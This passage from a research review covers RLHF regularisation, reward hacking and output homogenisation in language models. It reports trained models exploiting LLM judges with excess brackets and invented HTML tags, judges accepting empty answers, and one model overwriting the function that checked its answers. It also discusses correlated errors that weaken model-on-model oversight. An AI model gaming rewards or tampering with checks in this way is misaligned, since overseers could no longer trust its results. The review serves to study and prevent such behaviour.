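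Khalaf and colleagues also study softer selection rules. Soft best-of-n returns each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). If ten candidates include one exploit that scores 5 and nine ordinary answers that score 1, strict selection always returns the exploit, while the soft rule with λ = 0.5 returns it 45% of the time. Best-of-Poisson keeps strict selection but draws the number of candidates at random. When scores follow a uniform distribution, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the optimum's at the same average reward. The operator must choose a setting for each rule. Khalaf and colleagues provide a procedure for finding the best one, but it needs example answers whose true quality is known.

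### Penalising sharp peaks

A KL penalty restricts every large change from the reference model, including changes that are scored correctly by the reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that exploits often occur at sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to an answer, such as odd formatting, greatly changes its score. Their method, gradient regularisation, penalises the squared size of the reward's gradient with respect to the model's parameters, which steers training towards regions where the reward changes slowly. It does not limit the model's distance from the reference model.

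They trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with either an automatic answer checker or a small language model as judge. Both the checker and the judge received the correct answer. The table shows true accuracy on test problems.

| Training | Check, 0.5B model | Check, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
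| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, models learned to exploit the judge by producing excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model's accuracy ended far below where it started. The KL penalty prevented most of this damage in the larger model. With the automatic check, which is much harder to exploit, the same penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points. In these runs, staying close to the reference was worthwhile only when the reward had serious errors that a model could exploit.

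Gradient regularisation also did better in RLHF. After each method's strength was tuned separately, the 3-billion-parameter model's answers beat reference answers 59.2% of the time with gradient regularisation, 52.8% with the KL penalty and 44.2% with no regularisation.

Another of their experiments suggests that distance from the original model is a poor measure of risk. They kept the KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with the current one, which lets the model move further from the original over time. On a summarisation task, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, several resets have the same optimum as a single run with a smaller β, but lowering β did not produce the same improvement, so the path that training takes must matter as well as the objective.

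The method could fail if a reward is wrong across broad regions, because the method treats such regions as safe. The theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas language models output discrete tokens. The largest model tested has 3 billion parameters.

Other researchers have also recently tried to locate the reward's errors directly. Dai and colleagues assign the lowest possible value to tokens that the reward model's training data does not support, and leave the values of other tokens unchanged. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, penalise answers that are outliers in the reward model's internal representation. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give less weight to an answer if a small change to the reward model would flip the sign of its advantage.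 None of these methods is designed to increase output variety.

### Does higher entropy lead to more exploits?

A model that explores can find exploits as well as solutions. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which exploits a model finds when a language model judges its mathematics. They considered 14 kinds of empty answer that some judges accept, such as a lone bracket. For each kind, they multiplied the starting model's probability of writing it by the judge's probability of accepting it. Multiplying the result by the 256 answers in each training step gives the expected number of times that exploit is rewarded per step.

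The untrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote such answers only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, and control runs from it showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The researchers therefore used SFT to raise the exploits to controlled rates, and trained without a KL penalty. An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest expected number of rewards per step. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that exploit in only six. No exploit with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step took hold.

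By this measure, an exploit with a probability of 0.001 that the judge always accepts would earn 0.26 rewards per step. If an entropy bonus or a higher sampling temperature raised that probability to 0.01, the exploit would earn 2.6 per step, which is above the lowest level at which exploits took hold. Lyu and colleagues did not vary entropy, so this is only an inference. The rate depends on the probability of the exploit itself, so even a model with low entropy would discover an exploit immediately if that exploit were already its most likely answer.

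In several runs, the model later switched from its first exploit to a second one that the judge accepted more often. In another run, the more effective exploit had already disappeared from the model's outputs, and the model kept using the first. Losing diversity can therefore keep a model from finding more effective exploits as well as better solutions.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that models trained by DPO with a higher β showed more reward hacking in later reinforcement learning, and attributes this to their lower entropy. However, its own proof sketch implies that entropy rises with β, which contradicts this explanation.

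Very few studies have directly tested whether an entropy bonus raises or lowers reward hacking. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) include one such test in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to score well in simulations of laws and other social rules, some of which had loopholes that real authorities later closed. They report that KL penalties and entropy regularisation changed the model's behaviour only marginally. This single experiment cannot establish whether the same is true for other rewards.

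Staying close to the starting model may have helped so little partly because many of the loopholes were already within that model's normal range. In the main results, reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes, but sampling the same number of strategies from the starting model found 54% without any training. A KL penalty protects against exploits that the starting model rarely produces.

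Once a model has learned an exploit, sampling more widely may not help much. *Countdown-Code*, a 2026 test of reward hacking in programming, describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to overwrite the function checking its answers. It did so 96.3% of the time when it took the most likely token at each step, and 85.0% of the time at a temperature of 1.

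## Sameness in open-ended answers and opinions

A flawed reward can also favor only one of many good answers. A request for a metaphor about time, a gift idea, career advice or a view on a contested question has thousands of acceptable answers. Sameness can mean that one model repeats itself, that different models give similar answers, or that people who use the models start to write alike.

Repetition within a model and similarity between models can occur separately. Suppose each of ten models always gives a single answer, and that answer differs from model to model. Someone who asks all ten still gets ten ideas. If all ten models instead draw evenly from the same hundred answers, no model repeats itself much, but asking ten models gives no more variety than asking one model ten times.

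### One model repeating itself

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, sampled ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts from each of 20 models. They wrote 100 of the prompts themselves and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. They counted the distinct answers, treating two answers as the same if someone who had seen one would gain little from the other, so the same story with new character names does not count as new. The classifier they used to compare answers was trained on 1,000 labelled pairs. It agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs according to the main text, and on 71% according to an appendix, so small differences between models mean little.

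A second score, utility, combines variety with quality. It assumes that after each answer the user has an 80% chance of asking for another, and repeats add nothing to the score. If ten answers are each rated 8 out of 10, utility is 8 when they all differ but only 1.8 when they are all the same.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
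| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Larger models in a family usually gave fewer distinct answers, although all the models tested are now old. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five answers printed in the paper, while eight people named eight different cars. Those eight people were the researchers, all from one institution, so a wider group would probably have varied more.

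This comparison is between one model and a group of people. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one person asked eight times would probably name the same car each time. Whether a model should behave like one adviser or like many depends on its role. The group is the better comparison if millions of people ask the same model instead of asking different friends.

Some tasks require unpredictability, though consistency may be reasonable for others, such as giving advice about cars. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 base models with four post-trained versions of each. They asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each model. The base models' answers were much closer to evenly spread, while Llama-Instruct, Meta's post-trained version, answered 7 most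 of the time.

West and Potts also had the models play hide-and-seek against an opponent that could read their probabilities and always searched the most likely place. With seven places, a perfectly random hider wins six times in seven, for a net score (wins minus losses) of 71 points. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 51 and Llama-Instruct scored −38. Predictability would be a similar weakness in a model that bargains for a user. However, they note that models worse at such games may also be safer, because unpredictable strategies are mostly useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

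### Different models, similar answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, drawn from a collection of 26,070 that people had sent to a chatbot. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.9, and the researchers used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. Among the 25 models reported in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a set of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore add little variety.

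A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Answers to different requests score 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe this figure as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison with answers from 43 of the original models. It looks at pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 when a language model sorted the answers by idea and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did.

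Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. Some convergence remains, but less than the raw scores suggest.

Another measure in *Artificial Hivemind* counts how many models wrote the 50 most similar answers to each request. The average was about 8 of 25 models. If every model had its own distinct style, one model would supply all 50. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models were indistinguishable, the 50 answers would come from about 22 models, so the result falls between the two extremes.

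The answers themselves are easier to interpret than their embeddings. In Jiang and colleagues' plot of metaphors about time, most answers compare time to a river, and a smaller cluster compares it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled every metaphor and found a river in 90.2% of the answers from the original models and 80.5% of those from 15 other models. Only 3.3% of the original answers involved weaving, and many other comparisons appeared a few times each. The models do concentrate on one idea, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

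Neither paper has a usable set of human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they might often choose that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### People who write with the same model

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write stories of about eight sentences. Some wrote without help, while others could get either one story idea or up to five from GPT-4. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how publishable they seemed, than stories written without help. But stories written with access to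 AI ideas were more similar to one another than stories written without it.

Each writer benefited from the help, but the stories became less varied as a group. A writer has little reason to give up the help, and a reader who sees only one story cannot notice the lost variety. The experiment covers one short task, so it does not show that people's thinking becomes more alike over years, which is Jiang and colleagues' larger concern.

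*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of research on output variation, describes similar findings. In one experiment, people who used a language model as a creative aid came up with ideas more like those of other users. In another, essays written with an aligned model varied less than essays written with a base model. The second result suggests that post-training contributes to the effect, since both groups had help from a model.

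### Several views in one answer

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that some of the diversity apparently lost in alignment now appears within single answers instead of across them. A base model may give one view in each answer, while an aligned model combines several views in one longer answer. This can be an improvement on contested questions, because a reader sees the main positions without asking again.

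Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphors partly support this argument. Of the 750 answers from their 15 models, 132 offered a list of metaphors instead of one, and most of these came from five models. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 across all answers but 1.9 among those that gave a single metaphor, so the lists accounted for much of the variety.

The lists were also similar to one another. Sculptors, pickpockets and weavers appeared 363 times in total. Only about 92 of the single-metaphor answers used anything other than a river, so at least 271 of those appearances must have been in lists, or about two per list. A list gives a user more ideas than a single metaphor does, but other users see many of the same ideas.

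Two other results show that models can produce more variety within one conversation than across separate ones. When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in one answer, the fully post-trained 70-billion-parameter Tulu model spread its numbers more evenly than the base model did, though it repeated numbers less often than random draws would. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the variety of the eight people when Zhang and colleagues kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time.

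The argument therefore applies to advice and contested questions, where one answer can cover several options, but not to cases where the user needs a single story, game move or recommendation.

### Counting only good answers

A base model's answers may vary partly because many of them are bad. Suppose a base model gives ten different answers, three of them usable, and a post-trained model gives four different answers, all usable. The second model gives the user more to choose from. Shypula and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore measure semantic diversity only among answers that meet a quality threshold. They report that preference-trained models score higher on this measure than base models, mainly because more of their answers meet the threshold.

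The utility score in *NoveltyBench* adjusts for quality, which can change how models rank. Llama-3.2-1B gave twice as many distinct answers as Llama-3.1-405B but had a lower utility score. However, Gemma-2-2B beat Gemma-2-27B on both measures. All of these models are post-trained, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of post-training.

Karouzos and colleagues' Olmo 3 results are a more direct test, since more than half of the diversity loss on mathematics problems remained when they counted only correct answers. Their results are compatible with Shypula and colleagues' because the two groups measure different things. A post-trained model whose correct answers are more alike can still give a user more distinct correct answers if it is right much more often.

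For creative writing, the result also depends on who defines quality. West and Potts had human raters make 720 comparisons between poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model and two post-trained versions. The raters judged the base model's poem the most original on all four topics but never the most pleasant, and they preferred it overall on only one topic. Preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. A quality threshold based on preference could therefore exclude some of the most original poems, although four topics are a small sample.

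Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with automatic scores from reward models and language model judges. The scores matched human ratings less well when answers were of similar quality or when raters disagreed, so they are a poor way to decide which unusual answers are good enough to count.

### Whether a prompt can bring out other views

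A narrow default does less harm if the user can override it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, where a model mostly expresses one perspective in ordinary use, from loss of steerability, where it becomes less able to take a different perspective when a prompt asks for it. For example, a model that suggests recipes with meat by default, but stops when a user mentions being vegan, has a narrow default and good steerability.

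To find out whether training damages both, they used questions about everyday decisions. Each question offered two reasonable actions that reflected opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model towards each end. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and also tested DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1. All the test questions were new, and some were about work or family, which the training left out.

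With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every question, though at first they could still take either side when instructed. As training continued, they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the prompt asked for, and the final Llama models could hardly be steered. RLHF and DPO also reduced steerability, and more training or weaker regularisation reduced it further.

Dierking and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise which of the two actions matched a described view. Performance on this test fell along with steerability, so they conclude that the models fail mostly because they don't recognise the right answer, and less because they refuse to give it. But a model that has learned to pick the trained side every time would fail this test even if it still understood the other view.

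Two of their results suggest that some of this understanding remains. Some models that no longer chose the opposing action could still write arguments for it, although further training removed this ability too. A short round of fine-tuning on recognition questions also raised both recognition and steerability in the Llama models from near zero to over 90%, while mostly preserving the trained default. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery.

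A prompt can therefore bring out other views after moderate one-sided training, but may fail to do so after extensive one-sided training. Commercial post-training combines many goals and is rarely this one-sided, so the experiment does not show how much less steerable deployed models have become.

### When models share errors

Agreement between models on metaphors is mostly a cultural concern, but shared errors are a safety concern because developers use models to check other models. If a model and its checker are each wrong on a share e of questions, say 10%, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong on a share e² + ρe(1 − e) of questions.

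| Correlation between errors | Both models wrong | Share of the first model's errors that the checker shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

The checker is equally accurate in all three rows but useless in the last one. The models' agreement rate is a misleading measure of this risk, because two models that are each 90% accurate are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent.

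Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They subtract it from the observed agreement and divide the result by its largest possible value. If the two models in the example are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the corrected score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

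Goel and colleagues report that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If that continues, using a second capable model to check the first will catch fewer errors than the second model's accuracy suggests. The results in *Artificial Hivemind* are not evidence that models make similar mistakes, since two models can write similar metaphors and still make different mistakes.

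### A medical question in four contexts

Sameness hurts in some of these cases and helps in others. Dhingra sorts tasks into four contexts by what each one rewards.

| Context | Goal | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Correct facts and reliable reasoning | Agreement |
| Safety | Keeping to rules however the user words a request | Agreement |
| Interactional | Usefulness, engagement and new ideas | Variety |
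| Societal | Fair representation of groups and cultures | Variety |

The table simplifies each context. In the epistemic context, Dhingra treats divergent reasoning as unreliable, but trying different approaches to a hard problem can raise the chance that one succeeds. In the societal context, it matters which characteristic varies. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that diversity has meaning only relative to a context that the people affected help to define. When Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, the model by default wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. Many such stories could differ in wording and plot while all making the nurse a woman.

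Dhingra applies the framework to the question "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" The epistemic context requires every answer to agree on medical facts such as drug interactions, and the safety context requires every answer to leave out dangerous doses. The interactional context calls for a range of treatments, such as medicines and therapy. These demands are compatible because they apply to different parts of the answer. A single answer can include the range of treatments, so a model that gives everyone the same good list could meet all three demands.

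Patients differ, however, and the same list may not suit all of them. Dhingra notes elsewhere that leaving out a patient's age or race can avoid stereotypes but make a diagnosis less accurate. Good medical advice should therefore vary between patients but stay the same when one patient asks again. Entropy can express this distinction, because the entropy of the advice across all patients is the sum of

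- the information that the advice carries about the patient
- the average entropy that remains for a given patient.

Suppose half of all patients need drug A and the other half need drug B. A model that always recommends the right drug has an entropy of 0.69 nats across patients, all of it because patients need different drugs. A model that picks between the two drugs at random has the same entropy but recommends the wrong drug to half the patients. Both models would fall at the same point on Dhingra's single scale from sameness to variety.

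## Training objectives that aim for both quality and diversity

Quality and diversity trade off only when a task's acceptable answers differ in quality. If a request has ten answers worth 10 points each, a model averages 10 whether it always gives the same one or spreads its probability over all ten. If a request has three answers worth 10, 9 and 8 points, a model that gives each equally often averages 9, and only a model that always gives the best one averages 10.

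The usual objectives can lose variety even in the first case, and several groups have tried to prevent this by changing the objective. A fair test compares variety at equal quality. It should also include sampling at a higher temperature as a baseline, because that adds variety without retraining.

### Splitting the KL penalty

Soft preference learning, from Slocum and colleagues, gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights, α for the entropy bonus and β for the pull towards the reference model. The objective becomes

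Σ π(y) r(y) − α Σ π(y) log π(y) + β Σ π(y) log ref(y)

Setting α equal to β restores the ordinary KL penalty. The argument used earlier for the ordinary penalty now gives the optimum

π*(y) = ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose again that 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and that the reference model gives both equally often. The trained model's odds of giving A are then 1.5^(1/α), whatever the value of β.

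| α | Share of A |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 60% |

At α = 1, the model keeps the raters' 60/40 split. An ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 gives the same result here, but only because the reference model is evenly split. If the reference model instead produces A 90% of the time, the model trained with the ordinary penalty produces A 93% of the time. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, it produces A 65% of the time, much closer to the raters' 60%.

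The new optimum equals the ordinary optimum with a temperature of α/β applied to its whole-answer probabilities. This keeps the ranking of complete answers, whereas a temperature applied token by token can change it. Slocum and colleagues got their best results between the ordinary penalty and α = 1, and suggest that giving the majority some extra weight helps because it cancels raters' mistakes.

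### Tests of soft preference learning

In the main test, Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF with either DPO or soft preference learning and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 new prompts. They made nine comparisons by pairing each of three measures of diversity with each of three measures of quality, one of which was a judge's comparison with GPT-4's answers. The baselines were DPO at temperatures from 1 to 1.5, and DPO with top-p, top-k or min-p sampling at temperatures that extended above 1.5. Soft preference learning had a better trade-off than temperature alone in all nine comparisons, and better than every sampling method in six. The quality of its answers still fell as α rose, but they never became mostly nonsense.

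In the second test, a similar model had up to 128 attempts at each mathematics problem, and the table shows the share it solved. The hard GSM8K problems are those that another Mistral model needed more than 64 attempts to solve.

| Training and sampling | GSM8K, medium | GSM8K, hard | MATH, medium | MATH, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.3% | 48.8% | 69.1% | 28.0% |
| DPO, temperature 1.1 | 80.2% | 54.1% | 62.7% | 30.6% |
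| Soft preference learning, α/β = 1.1 | 81.1% | 58.3% | 62.0% | 29.2% |
| Soft preference learning, α/β = 1.2 | 74.4% | 43.1% | 67.0% | 31.9% |

In this test, extra variety helped on hard problems and hurt on medium ones. Soft preference learning beat a tuned temperature by 4 points on hard GSM8K problems and 1 point on hard MATH problems, with a different α/β for each. Both hard sets come from samples of only 200 problems. With min-p added to both methods, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and soft preference learning did best on hard MATH problems.

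Soft preference learning also improved calibration on two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU. DPO made the model's calibration worse than it was before preference training, while larger values of α/β made it better than before, with accuracy similar to DPO's. Because each answer is a single letter, a temperature applied to the whole answer is the same as an ordinary per-token temperature. Temperature scaling might therefore improve calibration as much without retraining, but the experiment did not include it.

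To measure the range of political views, Slocum and colleagues collected 32 answers to each of 60 statements, and a judge model rated how far each answer agreed with the statement. At α/β = 2, the ratings varied more than under DPO and about as much as under DPO at a temperature of 1.4, but with more coherent text. Nobody compared this spread with the views of a real population, so proportional representation has been shown only for the objective's optimum. The coherent text can also be inaccurate, as in one sample answer that supports its view with a page-numbered Frantz Fanon quotation that looks invented.

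None of these tests covers safety, where the formula predicts that a larger α makes harmful answers more common. Suppose 90% of raters prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, and the reference model gives both equally often. The optimal model then gives the harmful answer about once in 3.5 billion attempts with α at 0.1, once in 59,000 with α at 0.2, and once in ten with α at 1. Here the minority's choice is an error that training should remove, so a developer would want a small α for such requests even if a larger one suits essays.

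### Maximising entropy at a fixed quality

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose QEMPO in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*. The method maximizes entropy while keeping average reward at least as high as that of the RLHF optimum. The RLHF optimum itself meets this constraint, so the solution has at least as much entropy. The resulting distribution is proportional to exp(λ × reward), where λ is a constant that depends on the required reward.

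This distribution is optimal under a plain entropy bonus, so it gives some probability even to nonsense. Pan and colleagues had a related problem when they used QEMPO in reinforcement learning. Entropy rose too far and the reward fell sharply, because the model could lower its loss by becoming more random on problems it got wrong. They fixed this by encouraging entropy only on correct answers.

A second version, QEMPO-KL, also limits the distance from the reference model. Pan and colleagues present both versions as distinct from soft preference learning, but the losses they use for training on preference pairs belong to the same family. For a preferred answer y and a rejected answer y′, all three methods minimise

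−log σ( α log [π(y)/π(y′)] − β log [ref(y)/ref(y′)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. QEMPO sets β to zero, and QEMPO-KL uses an α of 0.014 and a β of 0.01. Any difference between QEMPO-KL and soft preference learning in these tests must therefore come from the coefficients or other training details.

Pan and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models on a general set of preferences. The table gives diversity, averaged over wording, meaning and syntax, followed by a quality score from GPT-4o on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions.

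| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3 / 6.00 | 41.3 / 5.32 | 37.3 / 7.78 | 39.5 / 7.67 |
| RLHF | 40.4 / 6.30 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 38.0 / 7.80 |
| Soft preference learning | 42.7 / 6.29 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 37.2 / 6.71 |
| QEMPO | 42.9 / 6.54 | 43.8 / 5.82 | 38.7 / 7.92 | 39.2 / 7.84 |
| QEMPO-KL | 42.5 / 6.43 | 44.1 / 5.55 | 38.3 / 7.96 | 39.7 / 7.31 |

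QEMPO produced more diverse outputs than RLHF on all four models, by 1.2 to 2.5 points, with at least equal quality. On the two larger models, the quality differences were within the variation between runs. Soft preference learning did well on the Qwen models, but on both Llama models it reduced quality below the untrained level. This is the only independent test of soft preference learning here, and it suggests that the method's coefficients need tuning for each model.

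The theory does not fully explain QEMPO's success. The RLHF baseline used a β of 0.01 and QEMPO used an α of 0.004, so for two answers that the reference model gives equally often, QEMPO's optimum favours the majority more strongly than RLHF's does. The models trained for only one pass through the data and probably stopped far from either optimum. Pan and colleagues chose λ by hand, so nothing in the training enforces the quality constraint.

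The QEMPO paper also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, with correct answers as the reward. QEMPO and RLHF had similar pass@1, but QEMPO scored higher with more attempts, especially on harder problems. Neither experiment compares QEMPO with RLHF at a tuned temperature or tests safety.

### Rewarding rare correct answers

When training maximises average reward without a KL penalty, the more common of two equally good answers gains faster. Sinha and colleagues cancel this effect by dividing each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. In their simplified model, the logit of outcome i then changes at the rate

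r(i) − p(i) × R

where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes. Take the earlier example, in which right answers A and B start at 30% and 20% and a wrong answer starts at 50%. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the logits change at rates of 0.4, 0.6 and −1. B catches up with A, and training ends with each at 50%, whereas ordinary training left them at about 83% and 17%.

In real training, the method, IPS-GRPO, estimates each answer's probability as its share of the group. If 16 attempts produce A six times, B twice and wrong answers eight times, the scaled rewards are about 2.7 for A, 8 for B and 0 for a wrong answer. A lower limit on the estimated probability stops very rare answers from getting extreme rewards.

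Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles for which every valid answer is known. They trained Gemma-3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and measured what share of the valid answers appeared in a fixed number of samples. FlowRL is another method designed to match probabilities to rewards.

| Training | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logical expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
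| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than those the other objectives achieved. But the first figure for IPS-GRPO is the best of 15 combinations of group size and probability limit, and with groups of four the method recovered only 17.6%. The measure also leaves out the share of valid samples, so it cannot show whether a single answer became less reliable. A test on molecule design measures quality more directly. Within 10,000 evaluations, a small chemical model found 7,371 different molecules above a quality threshold, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, an established method. With a stricter threshold, the counts were 1,580 and 418. Neither test includes a tuned temperature or a safety measure.

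The method suits rewards of 0 or 1, because the target distribution then contains only correct answers. With graded rewards, the target can contain mostly mediocre answers. If one answer scores 1 and 99 others score 0.5, the best answer gets only 2% of the probability. The program must also detect when two answers are the same. If all 16 attempts are different essays, every reward grows by the same factor, and GRPO's rescaling cancels the change.

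If the reward is flawed, a rare exploit would get the same boost as a rare solution. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that more diversity can preserve undesirable outputs when the reward favours them.

### Separate roles and rare preferences

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes MODA, which trains one model to answer differently under different role numbers. During training, the model receives six copies of a prompt, with the instructions "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on. Each answer gets a reward for quality and another for its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five. An answer gets the second reward only if its quality passes a threshold set by the starting model's answers to that prompt. Penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and formatting tricks.

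The model gives its standard answer when it isn't given a role number. An operator can therefore use role numbers to get varied answers when brainstorming and omit them when asking for a fact such as someone's birthday. No single value of α allows both.

DivPO (Lanchantin et al., 2025) changes the preference pairs instead of the loss. It samples several answers to a prompt, takes a rare, high-quality one as preferred and a common, low-quality one as rejected, and then trains with DPO. *Forty Shades of Blue* compares both methods on Qwen3-8B. Diversity in the table is embedding distance averaged over four open-ended tasks. Three of these have quality scores: NoveltyBench, HypoBench (proposing hypotheses from data) and PreScience (proposing a research paper). The last column is average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, with no role numbers.

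| Model | Diversity | NoveltyBench | HypoBench | PreScience | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 4.58 | 4.03 | 4.25 | 62.9% |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 4.87 | 3.89 | 3.96 | 66.2% |
| MODA | 0.419 | 5.47 | 3.80 | 3.96 | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0.174 | 4.90 | 3.93 | 3.79 | 75.8% |
| DivPO, reasoning | 0.218 | 5.06 | 3.89 | 3.87 | 71.7% |
| MODA, reasoning | 0.695 | 3.39 | 3.71 | 3.68 | 76.8% |

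*Forty Shades of Blue* claims that training with MODA improves both quality and diversity. However, it measures diversity with role numbers and accuracy without them, so the two results describe different sets of answers. The varied answers were lower in quality than the starting model's in five of six comparisons. Some of the accuracy gain may also come from formatting, because Llama-3.1-8B scored 16% on MMLU before MODA training, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

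In one example, more variety led to a worse answer. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MODA's six roles named six different books, but one was *The Night Fire*, a crime novel that hardly fits the request.

The quality threshold matters, since a version trained only for diversity lost nearly all its accuracy when it used role numbers. The experiments do not compare MODA with sampling at a tuned temperature. They also do not test safety, though the paper warns that more varied answers could be misleading or unsafe.

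### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes with a probability for each, rather than a single joke, and picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. *Verbalized Sampling* recovered about two thirds of a base model's diversity in creative writing this way.

Favoring typical answers reduces diversity less here, because even a typical list contains several jokes. But different users may get similar lists, as happened with metaphors about time. If everyone gets the same five equally likely jokes, the effective number of answers is five, however many people ask. For a question with one right answer, always choosing the most likely answer is usually still more accurate than sampling from the list.

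Prompting does not necessarily preserve quality better than training does. *Forty Shades of Blue* tested String Seed of Thought, a prompting method that has the model generate a random string and use it to choose an answer. With reasoning switched on, the method raised Qwen3-8B's average diversity from 0.174 to 0.230 but lowered the model's NoveltyBench quality from 4.90 to 0.46.

### Diversity and safety across standard methods

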